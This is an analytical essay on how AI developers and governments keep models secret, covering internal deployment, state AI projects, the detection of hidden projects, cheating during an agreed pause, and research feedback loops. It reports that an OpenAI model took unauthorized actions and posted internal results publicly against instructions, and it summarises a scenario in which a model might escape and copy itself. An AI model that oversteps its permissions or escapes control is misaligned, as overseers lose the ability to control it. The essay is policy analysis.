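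| A finished model | Open-weight release and training on its outputs | Staff moves, theft, and publication or rediscovery of the methods behind it |
| How much it uses the model for research | No channel directly, but rivals can't tell how fast the leader is moving | Every channel that the company hasn't closed in some other way |
| The whole effort | Publication, release, and most hiring by rivals, who don't know whom to approach | Shared suppliers, independent discovery, and spies already inside |

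OpenAI sold access to o1 without explaining how it had trained the model. In 2026 it announced, without releasing the model, that an internal system had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Rivals learned that such a system was possible, but they couldn't query it or train on its answers.

Hiding how much a model contributes to research is a less familiar kind of secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies report what share of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones. They recognize that reporting this could reveal a company's strategy, and that a rival who saw the share jump might rush to automate its own research. This kind of secrecy can therefore make a race less intense, as well as hide who is ahead.

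### When hoarding pays

A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, user data, and some of the investment that a visible success attracts, all of which would help it develop the next model.

Releasing the model has drawbacks too, because rivals can train on its outputs, use it in their own research and see what is now possible. Cloutier and colleagues describe the history of language models as a repeating cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, deploys it widely and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. They see this cycle in the successive eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. A company that makes an advance but doesn't deploy it interrupts the cycle before its rivals can start copying.

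A company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time, so the two uses only partly conflict. Both draw on the same supply of chips, and selling the model may help rivals as much as it helps the company.

Whether the leading company does better by keeping a model to itself or selling access depends on how good the model is at research. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster. If the leader keeps it, it gains about three days of ordinary research each month on a rival that has nothing similar, which is hardly worth billions of dollars in lost sales. Suppose a later model triples the speed of research, while the rival's best model only doubles it. The leader then gains a full month of ordinary research on its rival every month, and it would lose that advantage by selling the rival access.

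A company benefits from keeping a model to itself once using it for research is worth more than selling access to it. That happens sooner if investors or a government will cover the lost sales. But the company gains little if its rivals already have an equally good model, because customers will buy theirs.

*All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes the incentives to keep models internal as compelling. A company can automate its scarcest resource, AI research talent, without competitors or regulators seeing it. Apollo expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and maybe only, inside the companies that build them.

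Companies also have options between selling full access to a model and selling nothing. They can sell a smaller version, or sell only to approved customers. They can try to stop customers from using the model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. They can also sell finished applications, which often earn more and reveal less about the underlying model.

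### The leading company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows this strategy month by month in a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to help with AI research. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after several competitors have matched its previous public model.

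In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, and the model triples the speed of its algorithmic research. OpenBrain says Agent-2 is too dangerous to release. The model might indeed be able to escape and copy itself onto other computers, but the company also wants to concentrate on internal research. It keeps the next model, Agent-3, internal too. In July, competitors release systems almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. By September, its newest internal model, Agent-4, speeds up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold.

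OpenBrain never stops selling AI. It releases something when competitors get close and keeps its best model for research.

The scenario also shows how a rival's lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. China's leading developer is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but, after stealing Agent-2, only two months behind in August 2027. In mid-2026 OpenBrain works at 1.5 times the normal speed, so six months of its work equals nine months of ordinary algorithmic research. Its speed rises from 10 to 25 times normal between June and August 2027, so the two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research.

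This outcome rests on several assumptions, most importantly that AI can speed up research this much even though experiments still need chips. In the scenario, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the overall speed-up in research to fiftyfold.

A second assumption is that having the best internal model matters more than having the most chips. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and the other American companies together have about 50%. They still fall behind because their models are worse at research and they don't pool their resources.

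OpenBrain also needs money and political support. Its revenue in 2026 is $35 billion, close to the $40 billion it spends on computing, and the US government later protects it from competitors who want regulators to slow it down. A company with lower sales or a hostile government might have to release its best models sooner.

Even then, OpenBrain doesn't keep its secrets very well. Chinese spies know about Agent-2 from the start, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4. Those who don't know are mostly the public, OpenBrain's American competitors and allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean only external deployment.

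The dates are the least important part of the scenario. Its writers explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How long companies have held models back

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck estimates how much outsiders miss. His median guess is that the information he would get by joining a leading AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees he asked gave similar answers. But he is well connected and was asking only about information that helps with safety, so most people and some rivals are probably further behind.

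The known delays vary a great deal:

| Model | Delay | What the delay covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | From the end of its initial training to its release in March 2023 |
| o1 | At least 10 months | From an early version in November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Claude Mythos | At least 4 months | From first internal use on 24 February 2026, with no public release by late June |
| OpenAI's long-running model | At least 2 months | From its announcement in about May 2026, with only internal use by 20 July |

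These figures don't all measure secrecy. OpenAI spent some of GPT-4's seven months turning the newly trained model into a product. The early version of o1 was presumably weaker than the one OpenAI released. Mythos was only partly hidden, because Anthropic gave selected users access in April and published test results. Buck points out that outside researchers could therefore judge its abilities without being able to use it.

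The o1 case casts the most doubt on premise 2. OpenAI had been working with an early version of o1 for at least ten months before previewing it, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview. R1 therefore came at least 14 months after OpenAI's first known success. Most of that delay came before the preview, and rivals followed quickly once they could see the result.

Buck thinks competition has since made companies release models sooner. A commenter in the discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* also doubted that companies were keeping models internal for longer, but added that the hidden gap in ability could grow even if the delay in months stayed the same. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month delay hides nearly five points of progress, slightly more than the 4.3 points that separated the best released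 models of four American companies in spring 2026. If research sped up threefold, the same delay would hide about 14 points.

The last model in the table can work by itself for very long periods, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI announced the model's geometry result but kept the model for limited internal use.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly described roughly what they had but restricted who could use it, which leaves more ways for knowledge to spread than complete secrecy would. In its account, OpenAI disclosed little about how much its model was contributing to its own research.

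### Withholding for safety and for advantage

A company might withhold a model because it fears that people would misuse it, or because it doesn't want rivals to benefit. Both reasons may apply, and outsiders usually can't tell which matters more. Either way, the company's own researchers can use the model while rivals can't.

Governments can also widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US government delayed Anthropic's Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The essay recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use. It argues that whoever first automates AI research will shape the systems that come next, so using a model internally may be more dangerous than releasing it.

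Delaying a model's public release slows the leader's own research only if the company also stops using the model. Whether it does so is therefore more informative than its stated reason for the delay. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after the model took actions nobody had authorized, and later restored limited access with better monitoring.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended, before opening it to wide internal use. Four months later, the public still did not have access. Some difference between internal and public access is reasonable, since a company knows its employees and can monitor them. But a model that helps to build its successor can cause problems even if no user is malicious.

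There is a good case for delaying public release, because a dangerous model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a few months' head start gives defenders time to prepare. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the longer-term effect unclear. It also allows that the greatest downside of release may be that it speeds up AI research everywhere, including at companies trying to catch the leader.

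In the gradualist argument, a takeoff stays shared among developers because releases help rivals catch up, even if they also make the whole field move faster. Giving access only to selected partners spreads capabilities much less, especially if none of them builds frontier models.

### What companies have to disclose

Outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). New laws only partly address this. Kwon and Casper compared the main rules in the United States and the European Union in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

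California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also review the risks before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word. The public gets a report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to somebody else.

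New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar. It also makes large developers register with the state, so officials will know which companies to ask about, but not which models those companies have. It has no equivalent of California's protection for some employees who report dangers. Neither state can independently check what a company tells it.

Kwon and Casper interpret the EU's AI Act as probably covering most models that a company uses only internally. But the company doesn't have to submit detailed reports on a model's abilities until it puts the model on the market. Before then, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

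Kwon and Casper also examined a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but only if they knew whom to ask. Its only enforcement mechanism is a ban on releasing a model without complying. A company could therefore run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out, unless an insider told them.

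These laws do little for diffusion, because rivals can't learn how to build a model from a confidential summary sent to a government. They are more relevant to premise 4. A government that knows a company is pulling ahead can regulate it or support its competitors, but it may not notice in time if it receives only an unverified summary.

Charnock and colleagues would go further and have companies report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The reports would describe, among other things, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, and how much of the training process a human expert reviews. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would be hard to verify without access to the models.

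For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examine their most capable internal models. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. This shows that a company can let outsiders inspect an internal model without handing its methods to competitors.

Taking part was voluntary, however, and a company with a large secret lead would have good reason to decline. Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out, or have its private information removed from the report. METR noted such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced some of its decisions.

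### What gets out anyway

Secrets about methods are hard to keep because researchers can explain many of them in a conversation. Buck often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and some companies track rumours about their competitors well. He also guesses that an ordinary technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't, and employees who leave for a rival take much of that knowledge with them.

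Some important ideas were never exclusive to one company. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. But companies don't always learn each other's methods through gossip. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew its method for training reasoning models.

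OpenAI's long-running model leaked a discovery while the company was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. It was told to share the results only inside the company, but it posted them on the contest's public page.

OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the method. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The discovery spread from one company's unreleased model to a rival's model without anyone changing jobs or stealing anything.

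This was a small improvement in a minor contest, and people could use it as soon as they read it. Most of what makes a frontier model valuable is harder to pass on. An employee can explain a training method in conversation but can't pass on a trillion weights that way. Leaks are therefore more likely to prevent a lasting monopoly on ideas than to give rivals a model as good as the leader's.

Commercial pressure makes companies release the models themselves, but this pressure depends on close rivals. Buck thinks OpenAI would now be under too much pressure to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, because competitors have narrowed its lead. He expects the pressure to weaken if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its own AI is speeding up its research. That company could delay its releases without losing many customers, and he thinks the gossip might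 stop as well.

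## Secret military and government programmes

A government can keep an AI secret for longer than a company can. It doesn't need customers, so it has no reason to release a model when rivals get close. It can classify the work, imprison people who talk about it and order companies to help. If any secret project gains a lead of years, it will most likely be run by a government.

To make AI progress abrupt, a secret project would have to be far ahead as well as unseen, which is difficult. Frontier AI takes a vast number of chips, which somebody has to make, sell, house and power, so a hidden project gets easier to find as it grows. How much this hinders secrecy depends on how the government sets up the project. It could build a programme apart from industry, take over or merge the leading companies, or pay a company to do classified work in a closed-off part of its business.

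| What it needs | Built apart from industry | Takeover or merger | Classified branch of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Has to buy or divert them | Gets the companies' chips | Borrows some of the company's |
| Power | Needs its own sites and supply | Uses existing data centres and can add more | Uses the company's supply |
| Researchers | Has to recruit them away from industry | Gets those who don't resign | Uses company staff with security clearance |
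| Data | Has classified data but few users to learn from | Has both | Has both, if the government shares its data |
| Concealment | Can hide its existence while it is small | Can hide its results but hardly its existence | Can hide both from almost everyone outside the company |

### A programme built apart from industry

The usual model for a state AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), it cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years. In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of American output. More than 100,000 people worked on it, and most of the world did not know it existed until August 1945.

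The Soviet government knew about the American atomic bomb project during the war. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. Spies inside the project, most importantly Klaus Fuchs, later passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved it a year or two, so even perfect secrecy might have given the United States a lead of only five or six years.

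A government that tried this with AI would start from a worse position. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, so the US government could hire the best physicists and lead the field almost at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies now dominate the largest AI computing systems. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, more than the entire Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), writes of up to $9 trillion in capital spending on AI over the next five years, an average of up to $1.8 trillion a year. A US programme that took 0.4% of national output would have about $122 billion a year, less than a tenth of that.

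Chips limit the size of a secret programme more firmly than money does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million AI chips produced so far and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. A secret programme would have to own nearly all of those to have a million chips.

Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. Under this assumption, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a twentieth of the computing power of a company with two million, and would work at about 22% of its pace.

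The programme would also need people and data. Ferguson thinks there are only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists, and if fifty of them vanished from public life, somebody would notice, as Flyorov noticed the missing papers. A government has access to intercepted messages and satellite images that no company can get. But companies learn from their users, who make up roughly one in ten people worldwide, according to *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

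A hidden programme could make up for some of this by copying. It could read every paper, run every open-weight model and steal from the companies, while sharing none of its own work. That might bring it close to the frontier, but it would need its own research to go further, and that would be slow with so few chips. To get years ahead, the programme would have to discover something that all the companies had missed.

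The US military once tried to buy discoveries of this kind. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes the Strategic Computing Program, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its planners drew a pyramid with faster chips and new computer designs at the bottom, a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle-management system in the middle, and machine intelligence at the top. Part of the motive was fear of Japan, which had announced its own AI programme in 1982.

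The pyramid depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule, and several didn't. Programs that worked in one carefully defined setting failed in others. For example, a vision system that could guide a vehicle was no use in a factory. More computing power didn't fix this. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget at the end of 1985, and by 1990 the programme's original AI goals had disappeared. Its work on speech and language went better and had both military and commercial uses.

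DARPA had money and feared a rival, but nobody knew how to build what it wanted. The Manhattan Project's physicists at least knew that splitting uranium released enormous energy. A state starting an AI programme now would be closer to the physicists' position, because companies have already shown that training larger models works, though only up to the present frontier. If going further takes a new idea, a state that wants to get well ahead of the companies would have the same problem as DARPA, and secrecy would make it harder to get outside help.

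### Taking over or merging the companies

A government can avoid starting behind the leading AI developers by taking them over. In the United States it might not have to nationalize them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and control how the market distributes essential supplies. A government that directed enough chips to its own project could in effect stop anyone else from training a frontier model.

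A project formed by merging several developers would work faster than any of them did alone. Suppose three equally advanced companies with equal computing power merge. If research pace is proportional to the square root of compute, the merged project works about 1.7 times (√3) as fast as each company did. The speedup depends heavily on this assumption. If pace were directly proportional to compute, the merged project would be three times as fast, and if it were proportional to the cube root, only 1.4 times.

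The merger also removes the leader's nearest rivals. Each of the three companies had two competitors at its own level, but the merged project's closest competitor is the company in fourth place. If that company was six months behind and keeps its old pace, a year later it will be behind by nearly 15 months of progress at that pace. The lag in calendar time grows less, from six months to eight and a half, because the merged project makes the same progress in less time.

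China has more and smaller developers than the United States, so merging them would speed up their work more. Ten equal developers would work about 3.2 times as fast merged as each would alone. But the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If four American companies shared the American total equally, a single Chinese project with all of China's chips would have a quarter of each company's compute and work half as fast. It could stay close by copying, but it couldn't pull far ahead without many more chips or a better method.

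An American merger would not face that limit. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that a US national project could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private chips. Their first estimate gives the project $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths spent on hardware. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, that is enough to perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) in 100 days.

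Their second estimate extends the trend in sales of Nvidia's chips to American buyers. On that trend, the project would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and could do a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote, and thought a run of that size would happen roughly two years earlier than on the existing trend.

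The first estimate assumes a generous budget. Berg and Ho based it on NASA's share of American output at the height of the Apollo programme, which they put at 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service counts only Apollo and gets 0.4%, the same as for the Manhattan Project. That share would halve the estimate. Berg and Ho also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that money can't do much to shorten the series of trial runs developers do before a very large run.

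Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing compute, without any extra money, would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, which is equivalent to about a year of progress. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, that would roughly double the pace.

Hardly any of this could be kept secret. The 27 million chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho suggest powering them with new gas-fired power stations in one region. Thousands of employees would know that their employer had changed. The government could still hide how good its models were, and it would have one organization to guard instead of three. Foreign governments would therefore know about the project but not how far ahead it was, which was roughly the Soviet Union's position in 1942.

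### A classified branch inside a company

A government that wants to hide even the existence of an AI project does better to put it inside a company. The company already has the chips, its purchases look normal, and its data centres would use a lot of electricity anyway. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, working on AI. A classified project with 100,000 of them would have about 2% of the total. Daily satellite photographs of a data centre would not show that one hall was running a different model.

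The branch could also begin with the company's best unreleased model, so it would never have to catch up. It could train the model further on classified material, for example to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. A small team might well get far ahead of everyone else in one such skill.

The branch would struggle to stay ahead of the company's main research in general ability, because it has only a fraction of the company's chips. It could do so only if the government paid for a much larger share of the computing, which customers and investors would notice. The branch also has trouble keeping its methods secret, because its researchers work near the company's other researchers and some will return to commercial work. A useful discovery could spread through the company this way and later reach competitors, without anyone naming its source.

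Public-key cryptography shows how long such a discovery can stay hidden, and how little its owner may gain from it. It lets two people send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had shown by 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in America in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published an equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had been first.

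A few mathematicians at GCHQ kept a major discovery in cryptography secret for more than 20 years, but they were ahead of the public for only three to six, because outsiders found it independently, without a leak. GCHQ made little practical use of the idea in the meantime. A secret AI algorithm would probably stay exclusive for less time, because many well-funded companies are now looking for better ways to train AI, whereas very few people outside government worked on cryptography in 1970. An algorithm that also needs a huge data centre might stay exclusive for longer, because fewer people could try it out.

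Even a government that gets ahead has to put its AI to use. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, who often saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Secrecy makes adoption harder, since officers can't practise with a system they aren't allowed to know about. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a handful of people with a capable model could carry them out without retraining an army.

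### The case for a state project and the case against

Aschenbrenner wants the American government to lead AGI development, and in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that it would eventually agree. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness is military. He writes that in the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in AI far beyond human ability could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress were fast. But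 the coalition's soldiers already had their more advanced weapons and knew how to use them. An AI that is one year ahead would still have to design such weapons, and somebody would have to build them.

His other reasons depend less on this comparison. He argues that companies protect their secrets so badly that China could steal their methods or finished weights and race ahead, and that only a government could prevent this. He also wants a lead long enough to leave time for safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to check that it controls its AI, which it couldn't do with a lead of two months.

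*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that companies will probably never accept the security the work requires, for cultural and economic reasons. It calls for a new data centre with security designed in from the start. The proposed project would also work with American intelligence agencies to disrupt similar projects in hostile countries. This disruption would lengthen America's lead by slowing its rivals, and it would give other countries good reason to fear the project.

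Katzke and Futerman base their case against a state project on that fear. They argue that a state can race for a decisive weapon without risking war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the work, or believe they can still win. Advocates of a race already assume that governments understand the stakes, and Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. That leaves a close race, in which victory isn't assured and any state that is careful risks losing.

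They also object that if the AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. They add that if the project succeeded, a few officials would hold more power at home than a democracy can safely give them, and the public would have had no say because the programme had to be so fast and secret.

The claim about secrecy is sound for a project with tens of millions of chips. It is weaker for a classified branch that could add a dangerous skill to a publicly known model. Katzke and Futerman also say that a project of this sort would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make a treaty against it easier to enforce. That would be true of a separate military data centre, but if a government took over the companies, the same chips could serve customers and train a military system at different times of day.

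### Whether governments are likely to try

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about a US state project. The participants assumed that, by 2035, an American developer would build the first AI to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They estimated the chance that the government would both decide when to start and stop training this AI and own the trained system.

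On average, the participants gave a 34% chance of a state project, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%. The participants gave only a 4% chance that a government laboratory would build the system itself. They gave 21% to a takeover or merger, divided among a consortium of laboratories under government leadership (14%), nationalization partway through (4%) and legal compulsion (3%). The remaining 9% was for a single private contractor, the arrangement closest to a classified branch. If there was a state project, they thought it almost as likely to belong to the military or the intelligence agencies (46%) as to a civilian department.

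IAPS had shown the participants a list of 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past advances in AI. A forecast based on this list therefore depends heavily on which group the forecaster puts AI in. Three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The 34% is best read as a sign that informed people take the possibility seriously and disagree about it.

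On the forecasting site Metaculus, 91 forecasters gave a median date of February 2028 for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Launching such a project is easier than reaching AGI first, and a separate Metaculus forecast quoted by IAPS gave only a 13% chance that transformative AI would come from a government project.

American policy so far points away from a government takeover of AI development. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme for AGI in November 2024, and Berg and Ho note that the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. But in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In June President Trump signed an order that, according to Ferguson, asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary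 government review 30 days before release. In September, the Associated Press reported, leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him on policing themselves.

China's leading models also come from companies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and has an interest in export controls, says that they have world-class researchers and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to mobilize once it grasps what AI can do, and notes that in a decade China built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement between the two countries. Axios reported that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which commits neither to any limit.

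A classified programme would not show up in any of these policies. Outsiders would have to look for its chips, electricity use and staff to find it.

### What could give a hidden project away

Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what it is computing, and an underground site may look like any other excavation. Electricity use is harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts. A government could stay off the grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years the same amount of computing would need only about 32 megawatts.

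Sales records can reveal a project that nobody has photographed, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Records are most useful for detecting a programme built apart from industry, because its chips must be missing from somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult, though nobody can completely rule it out. Records are much less useful for detecting a takeover or a classified branch, because the chips are still at their recorded location.

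A project could also spread its chips over many small sites and train one model across all of them. That would avoid a conspicuous building, but more people would have to know about the project. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI, considers a network of tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each site for setup and repairs, and MIRI doubts that any government could be sure they would all keep quiet.

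People matter even more for detection when the secret is a method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than earlier dangerous technologies, because its only substantial physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. It recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and the people close to them, and monitoring of payments for hiring staff and renting chips. It also suggests sting operations in which agents invite researchers to join a fictitious illegal project.

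Most of these methods come from plans for enforcing a treaty, which would open sales records to inspectors and protect people who report violations. Without a treaty, a government has to rely on its own spies and satellites. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

Intelligence agencies can also badly overestimate or underestimate foreign weapons programmes. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but by 1961 it had found only four. The Soviets got an atomic bomb sooner than American estimates, some of which were as long as a decade. A government that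 believes another country has a secret AI project may start its own, even if the foreign project doesn't exist.

### Less time to respond during a pause

How quickly a government must find a hidden project depends on how long the project needs to catch up. Gan works this out for a case in which two rival countries agree to stop improving their AI while both go on installing chips. The follower then breaks the agreement in secret. It is as far behind as on the day the pause began, but it has more computing power to work with:

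| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The reason is easiest to see with two equal countries, where neither has anything to copy from the other. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, which makes research capacity double every year. Suppose a cheat needs to do as much research as a full-speed programme would do in the first 12 months, while its capacity rises from 1 to 2. After two years of pause, its capacity is already 4. As in the earlier calculation of catch-up times, an equal rise in capacity means an equal amount of research, so the cheat is finished when its capacity reaches 5:

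12 × log₂(5/4) ≈ 3.9 months

Work that would have taken a year at the start of the pause now takes under four months. The follower's time in the table falls more slowly because part of its progress comes from copying the leader, and in Gan's equation extra chips don't speed up copying.

A rule that is strict enough on the first day can therefore become too lax. Inspectors who take 10 months to discover cheating are fast enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months, but a year later they are more than a month too late. Any time the leader needs to restart its own programme adds to the delay.

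Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. With the values Gan gives to winning, losing and avoiding disaster, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough. Maintaining that chance gets harder as the available time shrinks, and after about 19 months neither country would find the agreement worthwhile. These values are illustrative, and Gan says that some have no evidence behind them. The timing also depends on how fast chips accumulate. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last 11 months instead of 19. By the same logic, a pause that also stopped countries from adding chips would stop the time from shrinking.

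A follower that secretly reaches the level at which the leader stopped can also still lose. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader after a year. Even if the leader does nothing until the pause ends, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. The follower loses because it has nobody to copy once it is in front, and it has far less computing power than the leader. Its temporary lead would be decisive only if it could use it to do something like disable the leader's data centres before the leader restarted.

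## Whether close competition slows the growth of AI abilities

If the argument so far is right, several developers will stay close together, but they could all still advance very quickly. Gradual progress also requires premise 5, that progress by the whole field is not explosive. The main reason to doubt this premise is the research feedback loop, which can run in ten competing laboratories at once.

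### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

If AI did all of a company's research and the company's supply of chips never grew, better software would still let the same chips do more research, so every improvement would enlarge the AI workforce. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Progress would speed up only if the workforce grew faster than the amount of work needed for each new improvement.

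Economists summarize this with the return to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

Suppose r is 2. After one doubling of total research, efficiency has doubled twice, so the company has four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, because the total is now twice as large. Four times the workforce can do that in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41% while the work still doubles, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. In general:

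time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

Progress accelerates without any more chips or people when r is above 1, and continues but slows when r is below 1. Because computation has physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1, so a high r today implies only temporary acceleration.

### What researchers estimate

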